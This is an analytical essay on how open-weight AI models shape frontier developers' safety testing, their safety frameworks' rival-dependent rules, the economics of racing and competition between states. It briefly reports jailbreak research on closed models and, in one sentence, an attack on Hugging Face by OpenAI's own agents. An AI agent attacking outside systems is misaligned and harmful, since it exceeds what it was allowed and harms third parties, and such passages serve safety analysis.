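In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its launch in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers of newer models got less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, as saying that "there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

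Testers also complained that the tests had become shallower. OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuned versions of its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning shows more of what a determined attacker could get from a model, because an ordinary test can underestimate a model that refuses the task or has had little practice at it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. OpenAI also sometimes tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that is still in training, and a former employee called this bad practice.

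OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Four days after the report, OpenAI published new rules that rely on the same approach. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, follow if an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, asks for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. A company that updates its models every few weeks would struggle to test each one for six months even if it had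 no rivals, though without rivals OpenAI might have released fewer updates.

The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of how well a company tests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Its goal was to match everything that hundreds of outsiders had found in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the system met this goal in a comparison with bounties run over nearly five months. If software can quickly find what those people found, a short test can be thorough. But Anthropic assessed its own success, and a search for jailbreaks can't replace a laboratory study of what a model enables people to do.

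OpenAI seems to have allowed more time for testing in 2026 than in 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before deploying it. The first customers got the model on 3 September. Unless the outside evaluators had started earlier, they had about three and a half weeks, compared with a few days in 2025 and six months for GPT-4.

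In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can. The company said its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is OpenAI's own account, but it is credible because the company had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

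The 2025 framework also covers what happens if a rival is less careful. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

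OpenAI allows itself to lower its safety requirements for a kind of ability if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

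An open-weight release could clearly trigger this rule, and would make the last condition very easy to meet. If a closed rival's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's have to stop more than 60%. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective.

The condition about overall risk then has to be the main limit on relaxing safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI for an attack, and 50 of them can run an open model that is as capable as OpenAI's but has no safeguards. The other 950 try OpenAI's service. If its safeguards stop 90% of them, 95 get through, so 145 attackers in total have a capable model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped only 60%, 380 would get through, and the total would rise to 430. But if 900 of the attackers could already run the open model, the same change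 would raise the total only from 910 to 940.

How far the rule lets OpenAI relax its safety requirements therefore depends on how many attackers can use the open model. Attackers don't need their own servers, since dozens of companies host popular open models, though those companies can filter requests too.

Some open models may already be capable enough to trigger the rule. Anthropic's researchers judged in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build complete working exploits on its own, which comes close to OpenAI's description of a High model. Yet OpenAI does not appear to have used the rule. It would have to announce any adjustment under it, and its statements in August and November described stricter safeguards.

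A less noticeable part of the framework could have a similar effect. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gave this risk, so a capable open model could influence an ordinary release decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

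Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and in August 2026 it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.

### Anthropic's rule about its lead

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of danger unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no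 single company could slow down without regulation.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic had let people think the commitments were firmer than that.

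The new version also didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Some safeguards planned for future models became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting weights against theft by well-resourced attackers. Open rivals weaken the case for this standard more than closed ones do, because an attacker gains little by stealing a model if a comparable one is free to download. But while open models are some months behind, an attacker who stole a closed model would still get its capabilities months sooner.

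The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps two firm commitments that depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Under the first commitment, if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which the policy doesn't define in months. Suppose a significant lead means more than two months, and Anthropic needs six months to make the model safe. If its nearest rival is four months behind, Anthropic has to wait only two months.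 If an open developer closes the gap to three months, Anthropic has to wait only one.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as Anthropic refusing to stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor has released a comparable one. The July text is looser, because a secret model that Anthropic believed to be close behind would have the same effect as a released one.

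The second commitment applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and wait until it can. If even one competitor can't make that argument, the commitment doesn't apply. An open developer would find this especially hard, because it would have to show that its model stays safe even when users remove the safeguards.

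The table summarises how an open-weight release could affect each rule, assuming the model is capable enough.

| Rule | What a rival's open release could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: lower requirements after a less careful rival | Allow OpenAI to relax, with a public announcement |
| OpenAI: consider the risk from other companies' models | Make a release easier to justify, with no announcement |
| Anthropic: wait while it has a significant lead | End the wait, but only because the rival is close |
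| Anthropic: match rivals if all of them are careful | End the commitment |
| Anthropic: argue that its own model adds little risk | Strengthen the argument |

The last row refers to a separate procedure, which applies if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the decision. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument quietly than for OpenAI to use its routine comparison quietly.

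Anthropic's policy also includes a weaker promise to tighten its safeguards in response to competitors. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has used any of these rules. The July policy says the situation the rewrite was meant to address, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy, but did not say which part. The company can also be more careful than the policy requires. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it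 has since delayed training its next model.

### What open developers do themselves

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the nonprofit SaferAI found few safeguards in the model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test.

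Refusals alone don't make a closed model secure. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for everyone at once, whereas Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded.

Open developers have therefore begun to take precautions before publishing. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3, Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Meta says Muse Spark Open met the company's internal thresholds. Early access gives defenders some warning but leaves the published model just as dangerous. Removing training data makes the model itself less useful to every attacker.

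OpenAI has stricter rules for its open models than for its closed ones. Under its framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new safety assessment, and the tests should include fine-tuning. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). That reasoning resembles the marginal-risk rules. A weaker open model adds little danger if people can already get a better one. But the better models were closed services with filters, so the comparison holds only for abilities that the filters didn't block.

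AI Frontiers argues that people expect too much of developers' safeguards, because companies that build products on a model can filter requests, software makers can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. It accepts that governments might require independent tests before release but opposes restrictions based on speculative risks. In August 2025 it said that the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages, a claim that has been harder to defend for hacking since GLM-5.3 was released.

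Some companies now sell or publish safety filters separately from the models they protect. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against written rules. A company that hosts an open model can put this kind of filter in front of it, but an attacker running a private copy can leave it out.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. Chinese rules focus on political content and social stability, and a voluntary American programme that reviews frontier models for hacking risks reportedly covers only closed ones. In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. It said China would have to take part for the tests to be effective. It also thought new training methods might make open weights safer, and wanted tests to measure how much extra risk open weights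 carry.

### Open rivals or closed ones?

Accounts of the 2025 testing cuts disagree about which competitors worried OpenAI. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasises open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek, but it is a brief second-hand summary and adds little evidence. At least one of the three rivals named in the other accounts was also an open developer, since Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models in April 2025.

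DeepSeek-R1 had come out less than three months earlier, and Altman had admitted that it changed his plans. R1 very likely had some effect on how quickly OpenAI wanted to finish its tests. But OpenAI was also competing with Google and xAI that spring, and the tester who spoke of demand for o3 didn't mention a rival.

The evidence about Anthropic's policy change points more clearly to closed rivals than to open ones. The Indian Express names OpenAI, xAI and Google as the competition behind the change, and the policy never mentions open weights. Closed models were also closer competitors, replacing one another at the top about every seven weeks, while open models were about four months behind by Epoch's estimate. Anthropic also gave a political reason, that the United States had not agreed on federal rules that would bind everyone.

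Companies also loosen rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full safety evaluations from three months to six. It said that with the shorter interval, its teams had put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

In the second half of 2026, when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came close to the frontier, OpenAI added reviews and held back a model. Anthropic announced that it would draw up a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If open competition were the main cause of looser safety rules, closed developers should have loosened theirs most in this period. Open rivals may still have pushed OpenAI to loosen its rules, but if so, the pressure had less effect than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which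 gave the company an obvious reason to be stricter.

Open rivals therefore probably explain only a small part of the changes so far. They could matter more once models can automate AI research, because Anthropic's two firm commitments start to apply at that level. If an open developer published a model that capable after two weeks of outside testing, the same period Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, Anthropic would no longer have the lead that obliges it to wait, and its rivals would not all be taking the care it has committed to match. Anthropic could still choose to delay further, but neither commitment would require it to.

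## Does a good free model make leading less profitable, and does that slow the race?

A strong open-weight model might also weaken the incentive to race. If customers can get a good model for free, they will pay less for a slightly better one, so companies may spend less on building it. In May 2024 Jessica Taylor, posting on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, built a small economic model of this idea in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* She guessed that open models, if anything, make racing less attractive.

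### Customers pay only for the difference

Taylor imagines one company selling a closed model to customers who all value AI equally. Customers can always use the best free model instead, so the company can charge at most the difference in value between the two. If the free model is worth 10 dollars a day to a customer and the closed model is worth 30, the company can charge 20. Upgrading the closed model so that it is worth 40 would let the company charge 30, which is 10 more than before.

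| Value of the free model | Income without the upgrade | Income with the upgrade | What the upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better free model immediately reduces the company's income. But until the free model overtakes the old product, it cuts the income from the old product and from the upgrade equally, so upgrading still adds $10 per customer per day. Once the free model is worth $35, nobody will pay for the old product, and upgrading adds only $5. If training the upgrade costs the equivalent of $7 per customer per day, the company would train it when the free model is worth $25 but not when it is worth $35.

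Taylor also considers a company that knows a better free model is coming. If the free model overtakes the old product after *k* days of a period lasting *m* days, then upgrading at the start adds, for each customer,

k × (upgrade − old product) + (m − k) × (upgrade − new free model)

Over 100 days, with the free model rising from 10 to 35 halfway through, this comes to 50 × 10 + 50 × 5, or 750 dollars. Without the new free model it would be 1,000. Taylor finds this reduction unsurprising, because governments protect intellectual property so that people can profit from creating it, and giving a product away undermines that profit.

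*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about spending on safety. In its economic model, an open-weight AI model changes business customers' alternatives but not the amount invested in safety. This result comes from a short extension of the paper's main model, and it assumes that the open AI model behaves like the closed one.

### When the company has to survive

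Taylor's calculation compares the company's income with and without the upgrade, but leaves out whether the company could survive on either. Suppose the upgrade costs the equivalent of 3 dollars per customer per day and the company's other bills come to 1 dollar. With a free model worth 10 dollars, the company makes 19 dollars per customer per day if it keeps its old product and 26 if it upgrades. With a free model worth 35 dollars, it loses 1 dollar if it keeps the old product and makes 1 if it upgrades. The better free model reduces the gain from upgrading from 7 dollars to 2, but the company will now go bankrupt if it doesn't upgrade.

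The same goes for delays. Each extra day of testing costs the company 10 dollars per customer in the first situation and 5 in the second, so a company that cares only about profit should be more willing to wait when the free model is good. But the 10 dollars is a third of what it would earn with the upgrade in the first situation, while the 5 dollars is all it would earn in the second. (If we count failing to upgrade as losing the race, enmity in the Armstrong model rises from a third to 1.) A rich company such as Google could base its decision on the smaller dollar loss, but a start-up with debts might have to worry about paying its staff.

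A company could also drop out of the race instead of hurrying, since investors may refuse to pay for an upgrade that barely covers its costs.

Several people who replied to Taylor's post gave other reasons to doubt her conclusion. One suggested that a developer may care a little about not pushing the frontier forward too fast. It would then aim to be only slightly better than the best free model, and would release something better whenever the free model improved. Further discussion established that this argument works only if the first few points of advantage add more to the developer's payoff than later ones.

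The square root is a simple function with this property. The table compares how much the upgrade adds in Taylor's version with how much it adds if the developer's payoff is the square root of its advantage over the free model.

| Value of the free model | Upgrade adds (Taylor) | Upgrade adds (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 28 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 35 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 39 | 1 | 1.0 |

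With the square root, a better free model at first makes upgrading more attractive. The incentive peaks when the free model matches the old product, at 30, and then falls. The need to survive affects payoffs in a similar way to the square root, because the money that keeps a company in business matters more to it than the same amount added to a large profit.

Another reply was that a developer may want to own the best open model, for its reputation or to win customers later, even if it would like AI progress to slow down. When a rival publishes a better one, the developer has a reason to release its next model sooner. Taylor's calculation leaves out this kind of race because open models earn little directly. Meta's contest with Reflection to publish the best American open model could be an example, although nobody has shown that either company hurried because of the other.

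Someone else pointed out that founders of successful start-ups tend to believe strongly that they will succeed. So they may take a long time to cut their training budgets in response to news that AI is hard to make money from, and until then they will push to stay ahead.

Taylor's most serious omission, which she lists herself, is that open models also make it cheaper to train a competitor. A model worth 40 earns only 5 when the free one is worth 35. Nobody will train it from scratch at a cost of 7, but somebody might if published weights and methods cut the cost to 3. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, notes that most of the computing behind a frontier model goes into research and experiments, not the final training run. Chinese developers who publish their work can share much of that cost, and he thinks this could let them keep going longer than outsiders expect. One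 reply to Taylor added that the lower cost of catching up should matter more to governments than to companies, because governments care less about lost profit.

### Competition and innovation in other industries

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies innovate more. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) traces the disagreement to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that competitive markets are not necessarily the best at producing innovation.

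Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that society benefits most from a discovery when everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has a financial reason to pay for the research. A company can keep its discovery secret or patent it, but Arrow thought neither would fully work, because using a discovery tends to reveal it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Published weights are an extreme case, since the developer deliberately gives the product of its research to everyone.

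Arrow also gave an argument for competition, which economists call the replacement effect. When a monopolist improves its product, some of the new profit only replaces profit it was already making. In Taylor's example, the company could earn 30 from its upgrade but gains only 10, because it was already earning 20. A newcomer with no old product, competing only against the free model, would gain the whole 30. Competition that wipes out the old profit can therefore make a company keener to innovate.

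This doesn't restore the incentive in Taylor's model. A free model worth 35 removes the 20 the company was earning from its old product, but it also removes 25 of the 30 the upgrade would have earned. A free model strengthens the incentive only if it reduces earnings from the old product more than earnings from the upgrade. Suppose a free model worth 28 pushes the price of the old product down from 20 to 2. If the upgrade could finish long programming jobs that neither other model can do, and customers would still pay 25 for that, the upgrade would add 23 instead of 10.

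In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a theory that compares what a company earns if it innovates with what it earns if it doesn't. When companies in an industry are level with one another, competition cuts the profit from not innovating more than the profit from innovating, so they innovate to escape it. A company that is behind already earns little, so competition mainly cuts what it would earn by catching up, and it innovates less. Overall, the theory predicts that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, which on a graph looks like an upside-down U.

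They tested this on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how small profits were as a share of sales. By their preferred estimates, innovation peaks when profits are about 5% of sales, and is about 36% lower when profits are 10% of sales and about 44% lower when there are no profits. Successful innovation may also reduce the competition a company faces, so they used changes that governments had made for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

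In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that companies under pressure from debt may innovate more, and they found that the data fitted this. That gives some support to the idea that a company fighting for survival will keep upgrading. But they expected the effect to be strongest where competition is weak, and free models make competition stronger.

The leading American AI developers look most like the companies that are level with one another. A different developer takes the lead about every seven weeks, and one that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that others give away. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the era of reasoning models and every 213 before that. We would expect these shorter gaps if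 the two companies were trying to escape competition, but they were competing with each other as well as with the open developers, so we can't tell from the figures how much the free models contributed.

The theory fits the followers less well. Aghion and colleagues predicted, and found in their data, that the gap between leaders and followers grows as competition increases, because competition discourages followers from innovating. Open-weight developers have instead stayed a few months behind. One likely reason is that published methods and distillation make catching up unusually cheap in AI. Another is that Alibaba and Meta have other businesses and don't depend on profits from their models.

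A patent can protect an invention for many years, whereas a frontier model may have an open-weight equivalent within months. If that period gets short enough, even evenly matched companies will have little to gain by moving ahead. It is hard to place AI developers on the British curve, because their low profits come largely from heavy spending on research and growth, not from low prices.

### The argument of July 2026

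The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball, whom Scientific American identifies as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models slow AI development. He wrote that they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, such as spending on data centres and chips). He was surprised that people who want faster progress were so excited about them.

Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, describes the debate that followed. Ball distinguished between how fast people get access to AI and how fast the best AI improves. He thought open models were about as good as closed ones for access but seriously slowed improvement, because investors won't put billions into a training run if a free model soon matches the result. He suggested that eventually only governments might pay for frontier models. Neil Chilson objected that using AI to solve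 problems is also a kind of acceleration. That's a reasonable point about progress in general, but the race concerns the frontier, so the relevant meaning here is Ball's narrower one, how fast the best AI improves.

Ball explained in June, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a developer recovers much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release. Then competitors appear and the developer's profit margins shrink.

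A rough calculation shows how the lag of open models would affect profit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $10 million a day, after running costs, until an open model matches it. The developer would need 100 days to recover the training cost. With a lag of 130 days, as for DeepSeek-R1 at release, the model would bring in $1.3 billion. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days, it would bring in only $640 million, and the developer would have to train a cheaper model, charge more, or find more customers. In practice, customers don't all leave on the day a free model catches up, so the developer would keep earning for longer than the lag.

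Ball works for a company that competes with open models, so he has an interest in saying that they discourage investment. Nathan Lambert's agreement carries more weight because he used to build open models at Ai2. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert gave two reasons. Strong open models cut closed developers' margins, which leaves them less profit to put into the next model. They also make investors expect lower long-run profits, which makes it harder to raise money. He expected both effects to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

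Unlike Ball, Lambert welcomed the delay. He thought it would give people more time to solve the hard problems that come with new capabilities, and would leave less power with a few companies. The extra time would be worth less if closed developers also spent less on testing.

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He argued that competition usually speeds up innovation, citing OpenAI halving its running costs, Moonshot's new way of processing long texts, and the whole industry working harder to catch up with Claude Fable 5. None of these clearly shows a free model advancing the frontier. Lower running costs make AI cheaper rather than more capable, and Fable is a closed model.

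### What open models do to prices

The argument that Ball and Lambert share starts with prices, which open models do affect, but unevenly. Hindustan Times and *Kimi*, by the American investment firm Wing, give the average cost of completing a task in a set of tests in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $2.75 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | closed | $0.55 |
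| Grok 4.5 | closed | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek's most capable model | open | $0.04 |

DeepSeek's model cost about one-seventieth as much as Fable, but Kimi K3 cost more than two of the closed models. Wing calls K3 wasteful because it uses so many tokens. Prices per token can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reportedly needed significantly more tokens. If K3 needed twice as many, its output would cost the same as Sol's.

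Dubach paid $7.18 for his programming work with K3. He calculated that the same number of tokens would have cost $11.96 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on Fable 5, though those models might have needed more or fewer tokens. Tunguz found that the typical leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

Running an open model also costs money, and Stratechery stresses that this cost grows with every customer. Taylor left these costs out of her model. Suppose the free model is worth 35 to customers but costs them 8 to run. They gain 27 from it, so they will pay up to 13 for a closed model worth 40. If the closed developer can run its own model for 6, it keeps 7, compared with 5 in Taylor's version. A closed developer that runs its models very efficiently can therefore still make money when a free model is almost as good.

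Stratechery makes the same point about commodities, products that are identical whoever sells them. Suppose three suppliers can each make 10 units, at costs of 10, 15 and 20 dollars per unit, and customers want 25 units at 20 dollars. All three have to sell at about 20 dollars. The first supplier makes 10 dollars on each unit, the second makes 5, and the third makes nothing and will eventually fail if it has debts or research to pay for. When AI becomes a commodity for some task, the profit goes to whoever can do it most cheaply. Stratechery says that is probably Anthropic or OpenAI, because they serve so many customers and have had months of practice at each level of ability before their rivals reach it. It gives no figures for what either company spends on running its models, so this is an informed guess.

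Publishing a model's weights can most directly hurt the developer that publishes them. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its small V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host, which doesn't have to pay for DeepSeek's research, charged $0.18, or 36% less. This helps explain why Moonshot now asks large hosts for a share of their income. Ball's argument therefore applies to open developers too, since they also need money for their next model. Lambert wrote on Interconnects in June that some may stop trying to keep up with the frontier because they can't pay the rising cost of research.

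### Why customers still pay for closed models

Taylor's model assumes that all customers want the same thing, so a closed AI model earns nothing once a free one overtakes it. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on one general index than anything from OpenAI or Google, yet both companies still had plenty of customers, so that assumption must be badly wrong.

Lambert argues that people who use AI agents for difficult work will always pay for the best one, because a better agent lets them get more done. He says he would pay $2,000 a month for his. He compares the closed products to iPhones, in which one company designs all the parts to work together. Staff at SemiAnalysis prefer Fable to Kimi K3 partly because of this integration. Stratechery adds that people tend to stay with the first programming tool they get used to, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

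Changing models also costs money. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a formal model of competition between developers. In it, a company that builds a product on one AI model gains experience with that model and may have to rework the product if it switches. If the old and new models would give equally good results, the company keeps the old one. Switching costs can protect open models too. Lambert expects many businesses to pick an open model that is good enough for a particular job and keep it for years.

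These explanations come mostly from theory and from heavy users describing their own habits, and those users may not be typical. Broader research by Mozilla found that people now widely see open models as good enough for many tasks, although the models still trail in reasoning and complicated agent work, according to Hindustan Times. The price difference matters a great deal for simpler tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted programming costs about 10 dollars on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek.

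If customers keep splitting their work this way, closed developers will lose the income from routine tasks to free models and keep only the hardest tasks. They would then have to keep improving their best models, because customers still pay extra for those. This is close to the case in which competition hurts the old product more than the new one, and it would speed up the race.

### Revenue and investment so far

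One way to check whether free models are already hurting closed developers financially is to look at their revenue. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) grew by more than 65 billion dollars between May 2025 and August 2026. Tunguz wrote in July that the company was about to report its first profitable quarter. In the same period, open models went from a curiosity to real competitors for programming work.

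Profit is harder to judge. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) observes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both seem to regard AI models as profitable, even if appearances suggest otherwise. A model can earn back its training costs while the company loses money, because the company is already paying for a bigger successor. If free models shorten the time a model has to earn money, recovering those costs becomes harder, and the company will depend more on investors.

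Investment hasn't fallen either. Wing puts the combined capital expenditure of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at about 725 billion dollars, which is 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). The companies made most of these plans before Kimi K3 came out, though well after DeepSeek-R1. But total spending on data centres is a poor test of Ball's claim about the frontier, because it could keep rising even if OpenAI and Anthropic had less money for research. Data centres can run open models as easily as closed ones, and Wing expects K3 to be good for companies that sell computing power. Fireworks, which hosts open models, went from a valuation of 4 billion dollars to 17.5 billion in seven months.

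Anthropic's revenue is better evidence, and it counts against any large effect so far, though Anthropic might have grown even faster without open models. Stratechery argues that prices have held up because demand for the best models exceeds what the available chips can supply, which lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they could otherwise. Moonshot had the same shortage when it stopped accepting subscribers, and the customers it turned away had to find another provider.

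Once there are enough chips, closed developers will have to compete more on price. Stratechery doesn't expect this to ruin them, because it thinks agents will make the market for running models grow much faster than the cost of training. Developers could then earn less on each task and still afford to train the next model. Lambert's delay would follow only if the growth in use failed to make up for the lower prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* suggests that the first companies in trouble would be those that earn most of their money from the model itself and have not yet built other advantages, such as their own data or close relationships with customers.

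## Do open weights lower the stakes between states?

Open models can reduce what a company earns from being ahead, but a government may want to be ahead to get better weapons or intelligence, or because it fears a rival that has them. Open weights will ease competition between states only if they also make these military and intelligence advantages less valuable.

### Catching up gets cheaper

A commenter on Taylor's post argued that open models probably weaken the profit motive for racing but can strengthen the strategic one. Suppose China's government thinks it is too far behind in AI to catch up, so it spends its money on protecting itself from foreign AI instead. Then somebody publishes a strong model, and Chinese researchers learn enough from it to get close to the frontier. The government may then decide that competing is worth the money.

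Another participant objected that a lagging company could reason the same way. The commenter replied that a free model makes catching up easier but less profitable for a company, while a government cares much less about profit. Suppose, for illustration, that trying to catch up costs 30 and that succeeding is worth 100 if there is no open model.

| Who is deciding | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected gain after costs |
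|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with no open model | 10% | 100 | −20 |
| Company, with a strong open model | 40% | 50 | −10 |
| Government, with a strong open model | 40% | 100 | +10 |

The open model brings the government into the race but not the company, assuming the government's prize stays at 100. If the open model cut that prize below 75, the government would stay out too.

The commenter also suggested that the prize might not shrink, because a government may believe that the first country to get far enough ahead of all the others could beat them in any military or economic contest and take over the world. Almost all the value would then lie in having a large lead. An open model makes that lead harder to get but no less valuable. Suppose a country needs its model to score 50 points higher than its rivals' models. If the rivals' own models score 60, it has to reach 110, but if they can download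 one that scores 90, it has to reach 140. A government that considers 140 impossible may give up, while one that considers it possible will spend more.

China has since become the main source of strong open models, so the argument now applies better to countries further behind. Some of these countries have used open models as an alternative to racing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, with some government money, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither country seems to have tried to overtake the leaders as a result.

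### If the winner can't keep its model

The opposite argument is that a state gains less by winning the race, and is harmed less by losing it, if everyone ends up with the winner's model. Theft is the clearest case. Suppose a state would otherwise have sole use of a powerful model for 24 months, but foreign spies copy the weights after three. If each month of sole use is equally valuable, theft removes seven-eighths of the benefit of winning. The loser is also at a disadvantage for only three months instead of 24.

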